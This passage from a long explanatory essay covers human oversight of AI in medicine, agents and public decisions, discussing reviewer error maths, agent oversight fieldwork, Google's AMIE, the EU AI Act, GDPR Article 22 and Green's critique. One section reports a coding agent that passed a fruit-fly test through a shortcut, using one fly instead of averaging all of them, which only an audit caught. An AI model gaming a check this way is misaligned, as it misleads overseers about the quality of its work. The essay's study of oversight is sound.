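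They also warn of two gaps. The "theoretical gap" is that writers treat meaningful human control as a finished concept, although nobody has worked out what makes control meaningful in medicine, where many people share decisions and patients' values differ. The "labelling gap" arises when people treat the phrase as a mark of approval. A hospital might show that its triage program is under meaningful human control and conclude that it should therefore use the program, even if the program ranks patients by an unjust criterion.

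Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that much existing human oversight works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection, and they give three reasons. First, AI can spread existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. Second, a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms that fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Third, clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning the output properly. The experiments on clinicians who check AI advice support the third reason, and Obermeyer's study supports the first.

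The proposed remedies would spread control more widely. Clinicians would weigh the AI's answer alongside other views when discussing the patient, instead of approving or rejecting it. Liability would move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the systems. Communities would share in governing the systems and have the authority to suspend any that harm them.

The Viewpoint is an argument and does not report a trial of any of these remedies. The trial by Everett and colleagues lends some support to having doctors discuss cases with an AI system. Moving liability to hospitals and developers would give them a stronger reason to look for errors, and it fits the view that those who choose to use a machine should be responsible for the risk.

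The power to suspend a system is the most original of the three proposals, because it would give patients a collective form of control that consent cannot provide. A person can refuse an AI system for themselves, but the system can still be used on the next patient. It is less clear who would speak for a community, or what would happen if one group wanted to suspend a system that was another group's only source of care. A community board would also need the hospital's error figures for each group of patients, because otherwise its members would know only about the cases they happened to hear of.

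## Designing systems that people can oversee

To use its power well, a board that can suspend a medical AI system needs to know how the system performs. A clinician who can reject a recommendation needs a way to tell when to do so. Researchers have tried to work out what boards and clinicians need for oversight, and which of those needs designers and employers can meet.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person has:

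1. causal power, meaning that they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
2. epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve;
3. self-control, meaning that they can decide on a course of action and carry it out;
4. fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risks, with due regard for other people's interests.

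Suppose a hospital pharmacist reviews drug doses that an AI system proposes. One dose would be safe for most patients but not for the patient it is meant for, whose kidneys are failing. If all four conditions hold, the pharmacist sees the kidney results, rejects the order and has the dose corrected.

The pharmacist lacks causal power if the dispensing cabinet releases the drug before they click "reject". Sterz and colleagues call such a button a "pseudo-option". The pharmacist lacks epistemic access if the screen shows the dose but not the kidney results. They lack self-control if this is the three-hundredth order of a night shift and they can no longer concentrate. They lack fitting intentions if they notice the problem but let it pass because the hospital pays a bonus for clearing orders quickly. The hospital would have to fix the cabinet, the screen, the shift or the bonus, since a course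 on spotting errors would do little about any of these problems.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. On this view, the pharmacist is to blame for the overdose only in the bonus case. People seem to judge their own position in a similar way. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had a choice.

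A measure that helps meet one condition can undermine another. Reviewers who have to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, but if they must file a report after every override, they may let a doubtful output stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about interface design, adds that designers cannot stop people with bad intentions from taking the job but can make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying.

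Sterz and colleagues do not say how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the setting. A hospital could therefore conclude that its reviewers meet all four conditions even if they add more errors than they correct.

### Oversight beyond the single case

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. They describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to succeed. A person may take over when the system fails, catch its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. The experiments on clinicians suggest that the third is hard to achieve.

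The framework also divides oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, and a committee may restrict the system to certain groups or send it back for retraining. Compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts. This division is useful because it makes people responsible for catching the errors they are able to see. For example, the doctors who received the sepsis model's alerts could not have discovered its error rate, but a safety officer with the hospital's records could have.

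Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other. They tested the template only on paper and did not measure whether organisations that complete it have fewer failures.

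Relationships between colleagues are harder to put into a template. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals develop expertise partly by consulting one another, and that an AI answer that looks certain may discourage them from asking for a second opinion.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory grew partly out of work on radar, where operators had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. It separates two reasons a reviewer might miss an error. The reviewer may have low *sensitivity*, which is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, or a high *threshold*, which is how suspicious an output must look before the reviewer objects.

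Let $c$ again be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects and corrects, and $w$ the share of right outputs that they overturn. If the apparent evidence of error follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong outputs, sensitivity is

$$d' = z(c) - z(w)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. A reviewer who objects at random has a $d'$ of zero. The nurses and physicians in the vignette study by Choudhury and colleagues rejected half of the wrong recommendations and 16.5 per cent of the right ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.

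The reviewer in the earlier break-even example had a $d'$ of 1.39. The table shows what happens if that reviewer's threshold or sensitivity changes while the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases.

| Reviewer | $d'$ | Errors corrected | Right outputs overturned | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1.39 | 40% | 5% | 10.5% |
| Objects more readily | 1.39 | 70% | 19% | 20.4% |
| Objects less readily | 1.39 | 19% | 1% | 9.1% |
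| Distinguishes better | 2.5 | 80% | 5% | 6.5% |

If a manager tells this reviewer to be more vigilant, the result may be the second row, where the reviewer catches many more of the AI's errors but the total number of errors almost doubles. If all errors count equally, the reviewer minimizes the total by letting about four-fifths of the AI's errors through, because most outputs that look slightly wrong are right.

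The best threshold changes if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose again that the errors a reviewer catches are $h$ times as harmful as those they introduce, and that the AI is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. The reviewer should object when what they see is more than

$$\frac{1-e}{eh}$$

times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. With $e$ at 10 per cent and $h$ at 1, the ratio is 9. If missed errors are nine times as harmful, it falls to 1. The threshold is therefore partly a judgement about harm, which a hospital should make openly instead of leaving it to each reviewer.

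Warnings, penalties and paperwork mostly move the threshold. Better information, more time and practice with known errors can raise sensitivity.

Designing for oversight assumes that someone can tell which outputs are wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which may count as unfair by the standard set by the system's provider. But inviting one more woman would remove the difference, and an employer's reviewer may not have to accept the provider's standard. Two reviewers who understand the figures equally well could still disagree about whether anything needs correcting.

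### Passing control between person and machine

Roboticists have tried to avoid constant supervision by letting control pass back and forth between person and machine. According to Methnani and colleagues, the designer of such a variable-autonomy system must decide what to transfer and who can trigger the transfer. What is transferred may be permission to act, responsibility for certain tasks or access to information. In a human-initiative system only the person can trigger a transfer, whereas in a mixed-initiative system the machine can too. The designer must also decide whether control passes gradually or in steps, and before trouble starts or in response to it.

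The most dangerous moment is when a machine hands control to a person. Methnani and colleagues warn that the person may not respond to a request for help, so the machine needs something safe to do in the meantime. They also point out that the person immediately needs the right information in a usable form. Uber's car in Tempe met neither requirement, since it had no safe response of its own ready and gave its driver 0.2 seconds' warning.

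Methnani and colleagues cite evidence that some robots perform better when an operator can take over at any time, and they extend the idea to credit decisions. After Apple launched a credit card in 2019, some customers complained that women received much lower limits than their husbands, in some cases despite better credit scores. Apple's staff could not explain the decisions, which came from a system Goldman Sachs supplied, and customers had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the poor explanations and handling of complaints. Methnani and colleagues argue that a contested decision should pass to a named person who can inspect the system and answer the customer.

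This would have helped, but an ordinary appeals office with access to the records could do the same. The robotics research adds little here, because an appeal can take days, whereas a person may have to take over from a robot within seconds.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that good design can achieve high levels of both automation and human control. He puts the two on separate axes, whereas on Sheridan's ten-level scale more automation means less human control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the picture, sees a preview and can take another. An airbag has high automation and almost no human control, and a piano has the reverse. Shneiderman thinks that each is right for its purpose, but that designers should usually aim for high levels of both, as in the camera.

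The camera combines high automation with high control because the photographer can judge the result at a glance and a bad picture does no harm. A doctor who receives a treatment plan may need as long to check it as to write one, and cannot simply test it on the patient and discard it if it fails. Shneiderman supports his claim mainly with examples and design principles, which establish that high automation and high control *can* go together. Whether they do in a given case seems to depend on how easily a person can inspect and reverse what the machine has done.

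### What overseeing an AI agent involves

Inspecting the work of AI agents often takes a lot of effort. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They argue that a user who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to reach that goal, and that things can go wrong both when the agent plans the work and when it carries out the plan.

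They divide oversight into four components: knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do, observation of its work, control over what it may do, and timely intervention. Knowledge and observation correspond roughly to epistemic access, and control and intervention to causal power. Passi and Singh found that builders favour intervention, since a pause button is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. But a user who cannot follow the agent's work does not know when to pause it.

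People can oversee an agent after, during or before its work. *Auditing* happens afterwards. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer.

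Such reviews can take a long time. In another study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A person would need about half an hour to read those messages and check an answer that named two cities. Asking a model to explain itself is not a safe shortcut, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

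*Monitoring* happens while the agent works. Ryo, the lead researcher, used a simple graph to check an agent's analysis of how flies walk. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line on the graph should rise as the other falls. If it does not, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. Passi and Singh recommend showing users a few cues like this one instead of a scrolling log. However, Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible. The team examined the agents' work after each run, so the example suggests what a live monitor could show, but not whether anybody would react in time.

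*Steering* happens before the work starts, when the user sets limits and gives instructions. The team disagreed about how much to specify. With a sparse prompt, the agent had to choose its own method and did slightly worse. A detailed prompt risked giving away the solution the test was meant to elicit, and in one small experiment it also made the agent more expensive to run. Ordinary users face a similar choice, because spelling out every step takes up much of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

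These observations come from one laboratory, where experts had designed the tasks and knew what a correct method looked like. They show convincingly that a correct answer can hide a bad method, but not how often this happens. Most users would have less time and knowledge than this team, so they would probably miss more bad methods.

### Friction, breaks and planted errors

Mitchell, Passi and colleagues have compiled a list, mostly from earlier research, of measures for people who oversee agents. The measures are all meant to make people think when it matters and spare them the effort at other times.

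Some measures slow the user down. The interface can prompt users for their own view before showing the agent's, require explicit verification before a consequential step, or prompt users to state what evidence would change their mind. Other measures reduce the number of decisions users must make. The developer can define what the agent may do without asking, automate checks that need no judgement, and group related actions for the user to review together. A system needs both kinds of measure, because adding checkpoints without removing trivial ones will worsen the approval fatigue that the system is meant to relieve.

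In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) propose a medical version of such a checkpoint. An agent would have to involve a human when a decision crosses a preset threshold, for instance because it is high-risk or irreversible, and the record would identify that person. They have not tested the proposal.

To help staff stay attentive and keep their skills, employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, divide long jobs into shifts and have staff regularly work without AI. They can also ensure that reviewers do not benefit from approving the AI's output, and drop targets that reward speed.

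Finally, an employer can measure how well oversight is working. If reviewers spend less and less time on each case but approve just as many, they may have stopped checking. Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries", provide more direct evidence and, like reliance drills, give a rough estimate of $c$. A reviewer who catches 8 of 20 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 64 per cent. Somebody must also make sure that no planted error reaches a patient. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to perform well on the measure instead of the job.

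### A doctor who reviews later

Google's AMIE study is one of the most detailed attempts to design oversight into a medical system. Earlier chatbots required a clinician to supervise conversations as they happened, which limited how many patients the chatbots could serve. In the AMIE study, Vedadi and colleagues separated the interview from the review so that the doctor could review it at any time.

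AMIE is allowed to ask about symptoms and medical history, summarise what it has heard and answer general questions. It is not allowed to diagnose the patient or recommend tests, drugs or other steps tailored to them. Before the patient sees a reply, a second AI agent checks it for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. When one simulated patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE acknowledged the worry but said it could not discuss specific possibilities.

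The doctor then opens a "clinician cockpit", which Google designed with ten physicians. It shows the full transcript on the left, a structured note in the middle and a draft message to the patient on the right. Of the four conditions, the transcript provides epistemic access, and the options to edit the text or arrange a follow-up provide causal power. In interviews, however, doctors said they wanted more ways to contact the patient or escalate care.

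In the simulated comparison with human clinicians, the reviewing doctors did not know who had conducted each interview.

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI grader | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
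| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 7% | 17% | 20% |

The last row matters most for oversight. The reviewing doctors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in about 7 per cent of cases and made them worse in about 22 per cent. Their edits tended to improve the human clinicians' work, which left more to correct. The break-even formula predicts this pattern, although Vedadi and colleagues point out that some of the difference could be regression to the mean, since very good work has more room to get worse.

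Doctors improved the follow-up plans and were consistently able to correct details that AMIE had invented. But evaluators judged that they had failed to edit AMIE's message appropriately in 43 per cent of cases. The doctors had no special training for the task, and may have edited with billing or readability in mind while the evaluators looked for clinical quality. Doctors found reviewing AMIE's long notes demanding, even though it took about 40 per cent less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

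Google has since tested AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE interviewed patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic while a human supervised in real time. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, and AMIE's diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors. These results are encouraging about AMIE but provide little evidence about the supervisors, because they had no emergency to catch. The study also did not test delayed review. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* mentions a nationwide randomised study under way with the healthcare company Included Health.

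### Which measures have been tested

Delayed review has been seriously tested in simulation, where it saved doctors' time but did not reliably improve the AI's work. Few of the other measures have been seriously tested.

One of the most popular recommendations is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that making people think first partly counters the tendency to follow a machine's answer, though users like such systems less. But in the heart-sound trial, participants who answered first did worse than the others once the AI had broken down, and in the structured GPT-4 trial, answering first did not clearly help. Hospitals should test the measure on their own staff before adopting it.

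The evidence is stronger for restricting the reviewer's choices on some tasks. In conformal prediction, the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set contains only one answer, the system proceeds by itself. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Sterz and colleagues report that people who chose from such sets were more accurate on certain tasks. The method requires a fixed list of possible answers, so it would not help a doctor notice that a treatment plan omits a test.

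Case-by-case warnings helped the physicians in the trial of nudges. Training that exposes people to a system's errors can also help them spot errors later, according to research that Sterz and colleagues cite. However, flawed advice still misled the trained physicians in Pakistan.

The larger packages of measures are mostly untested. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining many measures but have not tested the combination on people who supervise agents, and Passi and Singh base their recommendations to builders and employers on their fieldwork. A hospital could test a new measure itself by randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without it and planting known errors among correct outputs. It would then count the errors reviewers catch and the correct outputs they reject.

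## Laws that require human oversight of automated decisions

The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes several of the same measures legal duties, though it does not require employers to run such trials. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products covered by other EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices (Annex I). Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or deciding who receives public benefits. Article 14 sets out duties for the provider, usually the company that developed the system. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

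### What the provider must build in

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person who oversees the system must be able to:

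- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

The first three items correspond roughly to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two to causal power. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output, so a person on the loop can satisfy it. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The item on automation bias is especially weak because, as the trial in Pakistan suggests, knowing about the bias does not reliably protect people from it.

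Banks objects that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter between one AI system and the person assigned to oversee it, when the quality of oversight also depends on relationships among users, developers and the people affected. For example, a caseworker who sees the same error every week can override it each time but needs the developer to fix it.

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer rejected 40 per cent of false matches and 5 per cent of true ones, and their mistakes were independent, adding a second reviewer would reduce the share of false matches accepted from 60 per cent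 to 36 per cent ($0.6^2$). It would also raise the share of true matches rejected from 5 per cent to nearly 10. That is a good trade if a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. But the benefit shrinks if both reviewers make the same mistakes, which seems likely when they compare the same two photographs.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could cover many of the most serious cases.

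### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. It must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use and to describe their oversight measures.

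The requirement that human reviewers have "support" may prove the most useful part of Article 26. An agency that gives a trained reviewer too little time for a proper check has arguably broken that requirement, although the Act sets no maximum workload.

The EU AI Act provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover for breaching these duties, though each member state decides to what extent it can fine its own public authorities. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says exactly how to comply with the duties or how to enforce them. Given the fines, the complaint about enforcement goes too far, but the one about compliance is fairer because the technical standard on human oversight is unfinished.

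### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
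| AI in Annex I products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use on those dates | The first significant change in design |
| Systems of that kind intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A benefits agency that introduces a system in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply. The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now support the development of "AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Commission can also limit requirements, including those of Article 14, for Annex I products if product law already protects people equally well.

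The details will come largely from harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. In October 2025, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the delayed AI standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the first such reference on 19 October 2026, for a standard on quality management.

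The standard on human oversight is further behind. DIN, the German standards body, published its edition of the European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. The draft contains requirements and guidance for any sector, but DIN says it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A benefits agency may still have to work out itself how many cases one reviewer can handle.

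The people who write this standard will help decide how much oversight is enough, which is partly a moral question, so it matters who takes part and whether outsiders can follow the work. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open.

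### When a human's role is only nominal

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and contains suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

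Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation can avoid it by adding a person. Wilson and colleagues think that most AI systems probably fall outside Article 22 for this reason. The people affected can still obtain and correct the data an organisation holds about them, so Wilson and colleagues go too far in suggesting that they have no GDPR protection. European data protection authorities also made the rule harder to avoid in guidelines they revised in 2018. They said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

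The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, which estimated how likely the applicant was to repay. SCHUFA would not tell the applicant how it weighted the data, and argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have been left without an explanation of the score, because the lender could not give one and SCHUFA would not have counted as having made a decision.

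After *SCHUFA*, having a human at the end of the process is not enough to avoid Article 22. But the Court did not say how often that person must depart from the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Reviewers may agree with a system often because they approve everything unread or because it is usually right. Testing whether they catch deliberately planted errors would help to distinguish the two.

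The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act permits more solely automated decisions than EU law does, provided people receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

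Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, objects in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Committee calls for a new law with duties along the whole supply chain and a single regulator, and rejects the idea that a human's "mere presence" in the loop makes their involvement meaningful.

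*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) explains that the Committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Independence may be the hardest of these to secure. In the heart-sound trial, participants who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's still changed many right answers to wrong ones.

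### Green's objection

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
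3. So oversight leaves many of the algorithm's flaws in place.
4. But the promise of oversight makes the algorithm seem safe and legitimate, so agencies adopt systems they should have rejected or repaired.
5. When people suffer harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to be in control.
6. So a rule meant to protect people from flawed algorithms can protect the algorithms instead.

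The experiments on clinicians support the second step only as a claim about what reviewers do reliably, since they did catch some errors. A Dutch scandal illustrates the third step. The tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for checking, and over the years it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official had to review each claim the model flagged but received no information about why its score was high. The model also treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, which an official could not have corrected by reviewing one claim at a time.

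The fourth step is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the promise of oversight. But courts sometimes reason the way Green fears. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, even though the company kept its method secret from the defendant. The court required written warnings about the score and said the score must not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion was part of the court's justification for allowing a score that the defendant could not examine.

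Green would replace these policies with "institutional" oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and present evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it. By comparison, Article 27 of the AI Act requires a public body to describe its oversight but not to show that it works.

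This proposal puts the burden of proof on the organisation that chose the system and can test it, but it has drawbacks. A trial with attentive volunteers may overestimate what tired staff will catch. Delaying the algorithm also keeps the existing process in place, which may be slow or prejudiced. A fair review would therefore compare the algorithm with the agency's current decisions as well as with an ideal.

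### What the human is there to do

Green's argument is strongest against the idea that an overseer will correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that legislators may want a person involved for other reasons, and they distinguish nine roles. Besides correcting errors, a person may take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those affected or bear legal responsibility. A person may also slow the process down, help people deal with the system, serve as a sign that somebody is in charge, or keep a job that would otherwise disappear.

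Each role calls for different working conditions. An official who helps claimants deal with a system needs to be patient and reachable by phone, but doesn't necessarily need the skill to find statistical errors in the system. An official who bears legal responsibility needs enough control over the outcome to make that fair. Without it, the official becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Some roles also conflict, since a person whose job is to slow decisions down will get in the way during an emergency. Crootof, Kaminski and Price conclude that lawmakers should specify which role they intend and regulate the human and the machine together. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about correcting errors and handling emergencies, whereas the GDPR's right to human intervention seems closer to giving reasons and protecting dignity.

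### Automating analysis and checking it

AI is commonly used to write analyses, and having a person correct the errors in them may defeat the purpose of using it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) contrasts two kinds of police software. A narrow tool, such as one that scores the risk of reoffending, produces a number with a known error rate, and the officer adds context that the tool lacks. A general-purpose model can write the whole analysis of a case file, which the officer would otherwise have written. To find a mistake in it, the officer must either already know the right analysis, in which case the model was not needed, or work it out independently, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

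Relins and Birks conclude that police forces cannot get the full savings of automated analysis while keeping full human judgement over it. If an officer takes 60 minutes to summarise a file and 45 minutes to check an AI summary properly, checking every summary saves a quarter of the officer's time. Checking one in five saves 85 per cent but leaves the rest unchecked.

Relins and Birks are right that an agency cannot have both the savings and the checking "in full", but they go too far when they call the whole idea of combining them incoherent. Checking is often quicker than writing, for example when each statement in a summary links to a page in the file. It saves less time when the danger is an omission, because the officer then has to read the whole file. An agency can still choose partial savings with partial checking, as long as it does not promise full savings and full safety together.

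Relins and Birks also doubt that anyone can say in advance which uses are high-stakes. Summarizing an incident report looks like routine paperwork, but it becomes high-stakes if a supervisor relies on the summary to decide whether a child needs protection. This is a problem for the AI Act, which exempts some Annex III systems that perform only a "preparatory task", unless they profile people. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed methods for evaluating it in specific policing tasks. Like Green, they would require the evidence before the system goes into use.

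### What a human requirement still achieves

Supporters of human oversight can defend the requirement even if reviewers miss many errors, partly because it gives people someone to argue with. Crick points out that the person affected may not know that AI played a part, and needs notice, reasons, a way to challenge the decision and redress. An official with the power to reverse the decision can provide much of this, even if they would not have found the error alone.

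Requiring human review also limits how fast an agency can do harm. Under the "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, the Australian government compared what benefit recipients had reported earning with an average calculated from their annual tax records, and demanded money back when the two differed. The average was often wrong for people with irregular work. Automating most of the process allowed the government to go from handling about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. Officials had sometimes used the same faulty method before, so manual review might not have exposed it, but they could not have applied it to so many people so quickly by hand.

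Delays from human review harm people whom the decision would help. An agency could reduce this harm by letting a system grant benefits automatically but requiring a person to make any decision to refuse or withdraw them. Mistaken payments would cost public money, but they would not leave a family unable to pay rent.

Finally, review creates records that an auditor can use to find out how often officials overrule the system and whether they were right, if officials must note why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. This is a weaker reason to require a human reviewer, because a law can require logs without one. The benefit also depends on officials writing specific reasons rather than pasting in a standard phrase.

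### One benefits decision

The Joint Committee notes that Britain's public sector already uses AI to detect benefit fraud, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). Suppose a similar system in an EU country reviews housing benefit. A cleaner called Inês receives holiday pay in March, and the system misclassifies it as a permanent rise in wages and recommends stopping her benefit. A caseworker with four minutes for each case approves the recommendation.

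The AI Act classes this system as high-risk because it helps a public authority withdraw a benefit. If the agency first uses it in 2028, the provider must enable caseworkers to interpret its output, perhaps by showing that the new wage comes from a single payslip. The agency must give caseworkers enough training, authority and support, and allowing them four minutes may not meet that duty. If the agency was already using the system before December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design, these duties may not apply until August 2030. Even full compliance would not guarantee that the caseworker noticed the mistake. The Act separately entitles people in Inês's position to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

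Under the GDPR, Inês could argue that the decision was solely automated because caseworkers approve almost everything. She would need the agency's approval figures to prove it. If the agency showed that caseworkers do examine each case, Article 22 and its safeguards would no longer apply. Oddly, evidence of meaningful involvement also removes the specific right to obtain human intervention under the UK's test. In both places she could probably still appeal under ordinary benefits law, but her rent might be due before anyone heard the appeal.

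Green's proposal would have required the agency to test its caseworkers before using the system. If it had planted 200 wrong recommendations and the caseworkers had caught 50, the agency would have had to give them more time or find another safeguard. An obvious one is to show Inês the wage figure before stopping her benefit, because she would recognise the holiday pay at once, while the caseworker might have to telephone her employer.

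An agency that asks the claimant also needs rules about what happens next. Robodebt also asked people to explain discrepancies, but often applied the faulty average if they did not reply. The agency should therefore have to keep paying Inês until it proves that her income has risen. If she does not answer the letter, perhaps because she is ill or cannot read it, a caseworker should contact her. This would be a better use of the caseworker's time than a four-minute review of the recommendation.

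## When medical rules let AI act without a clinician

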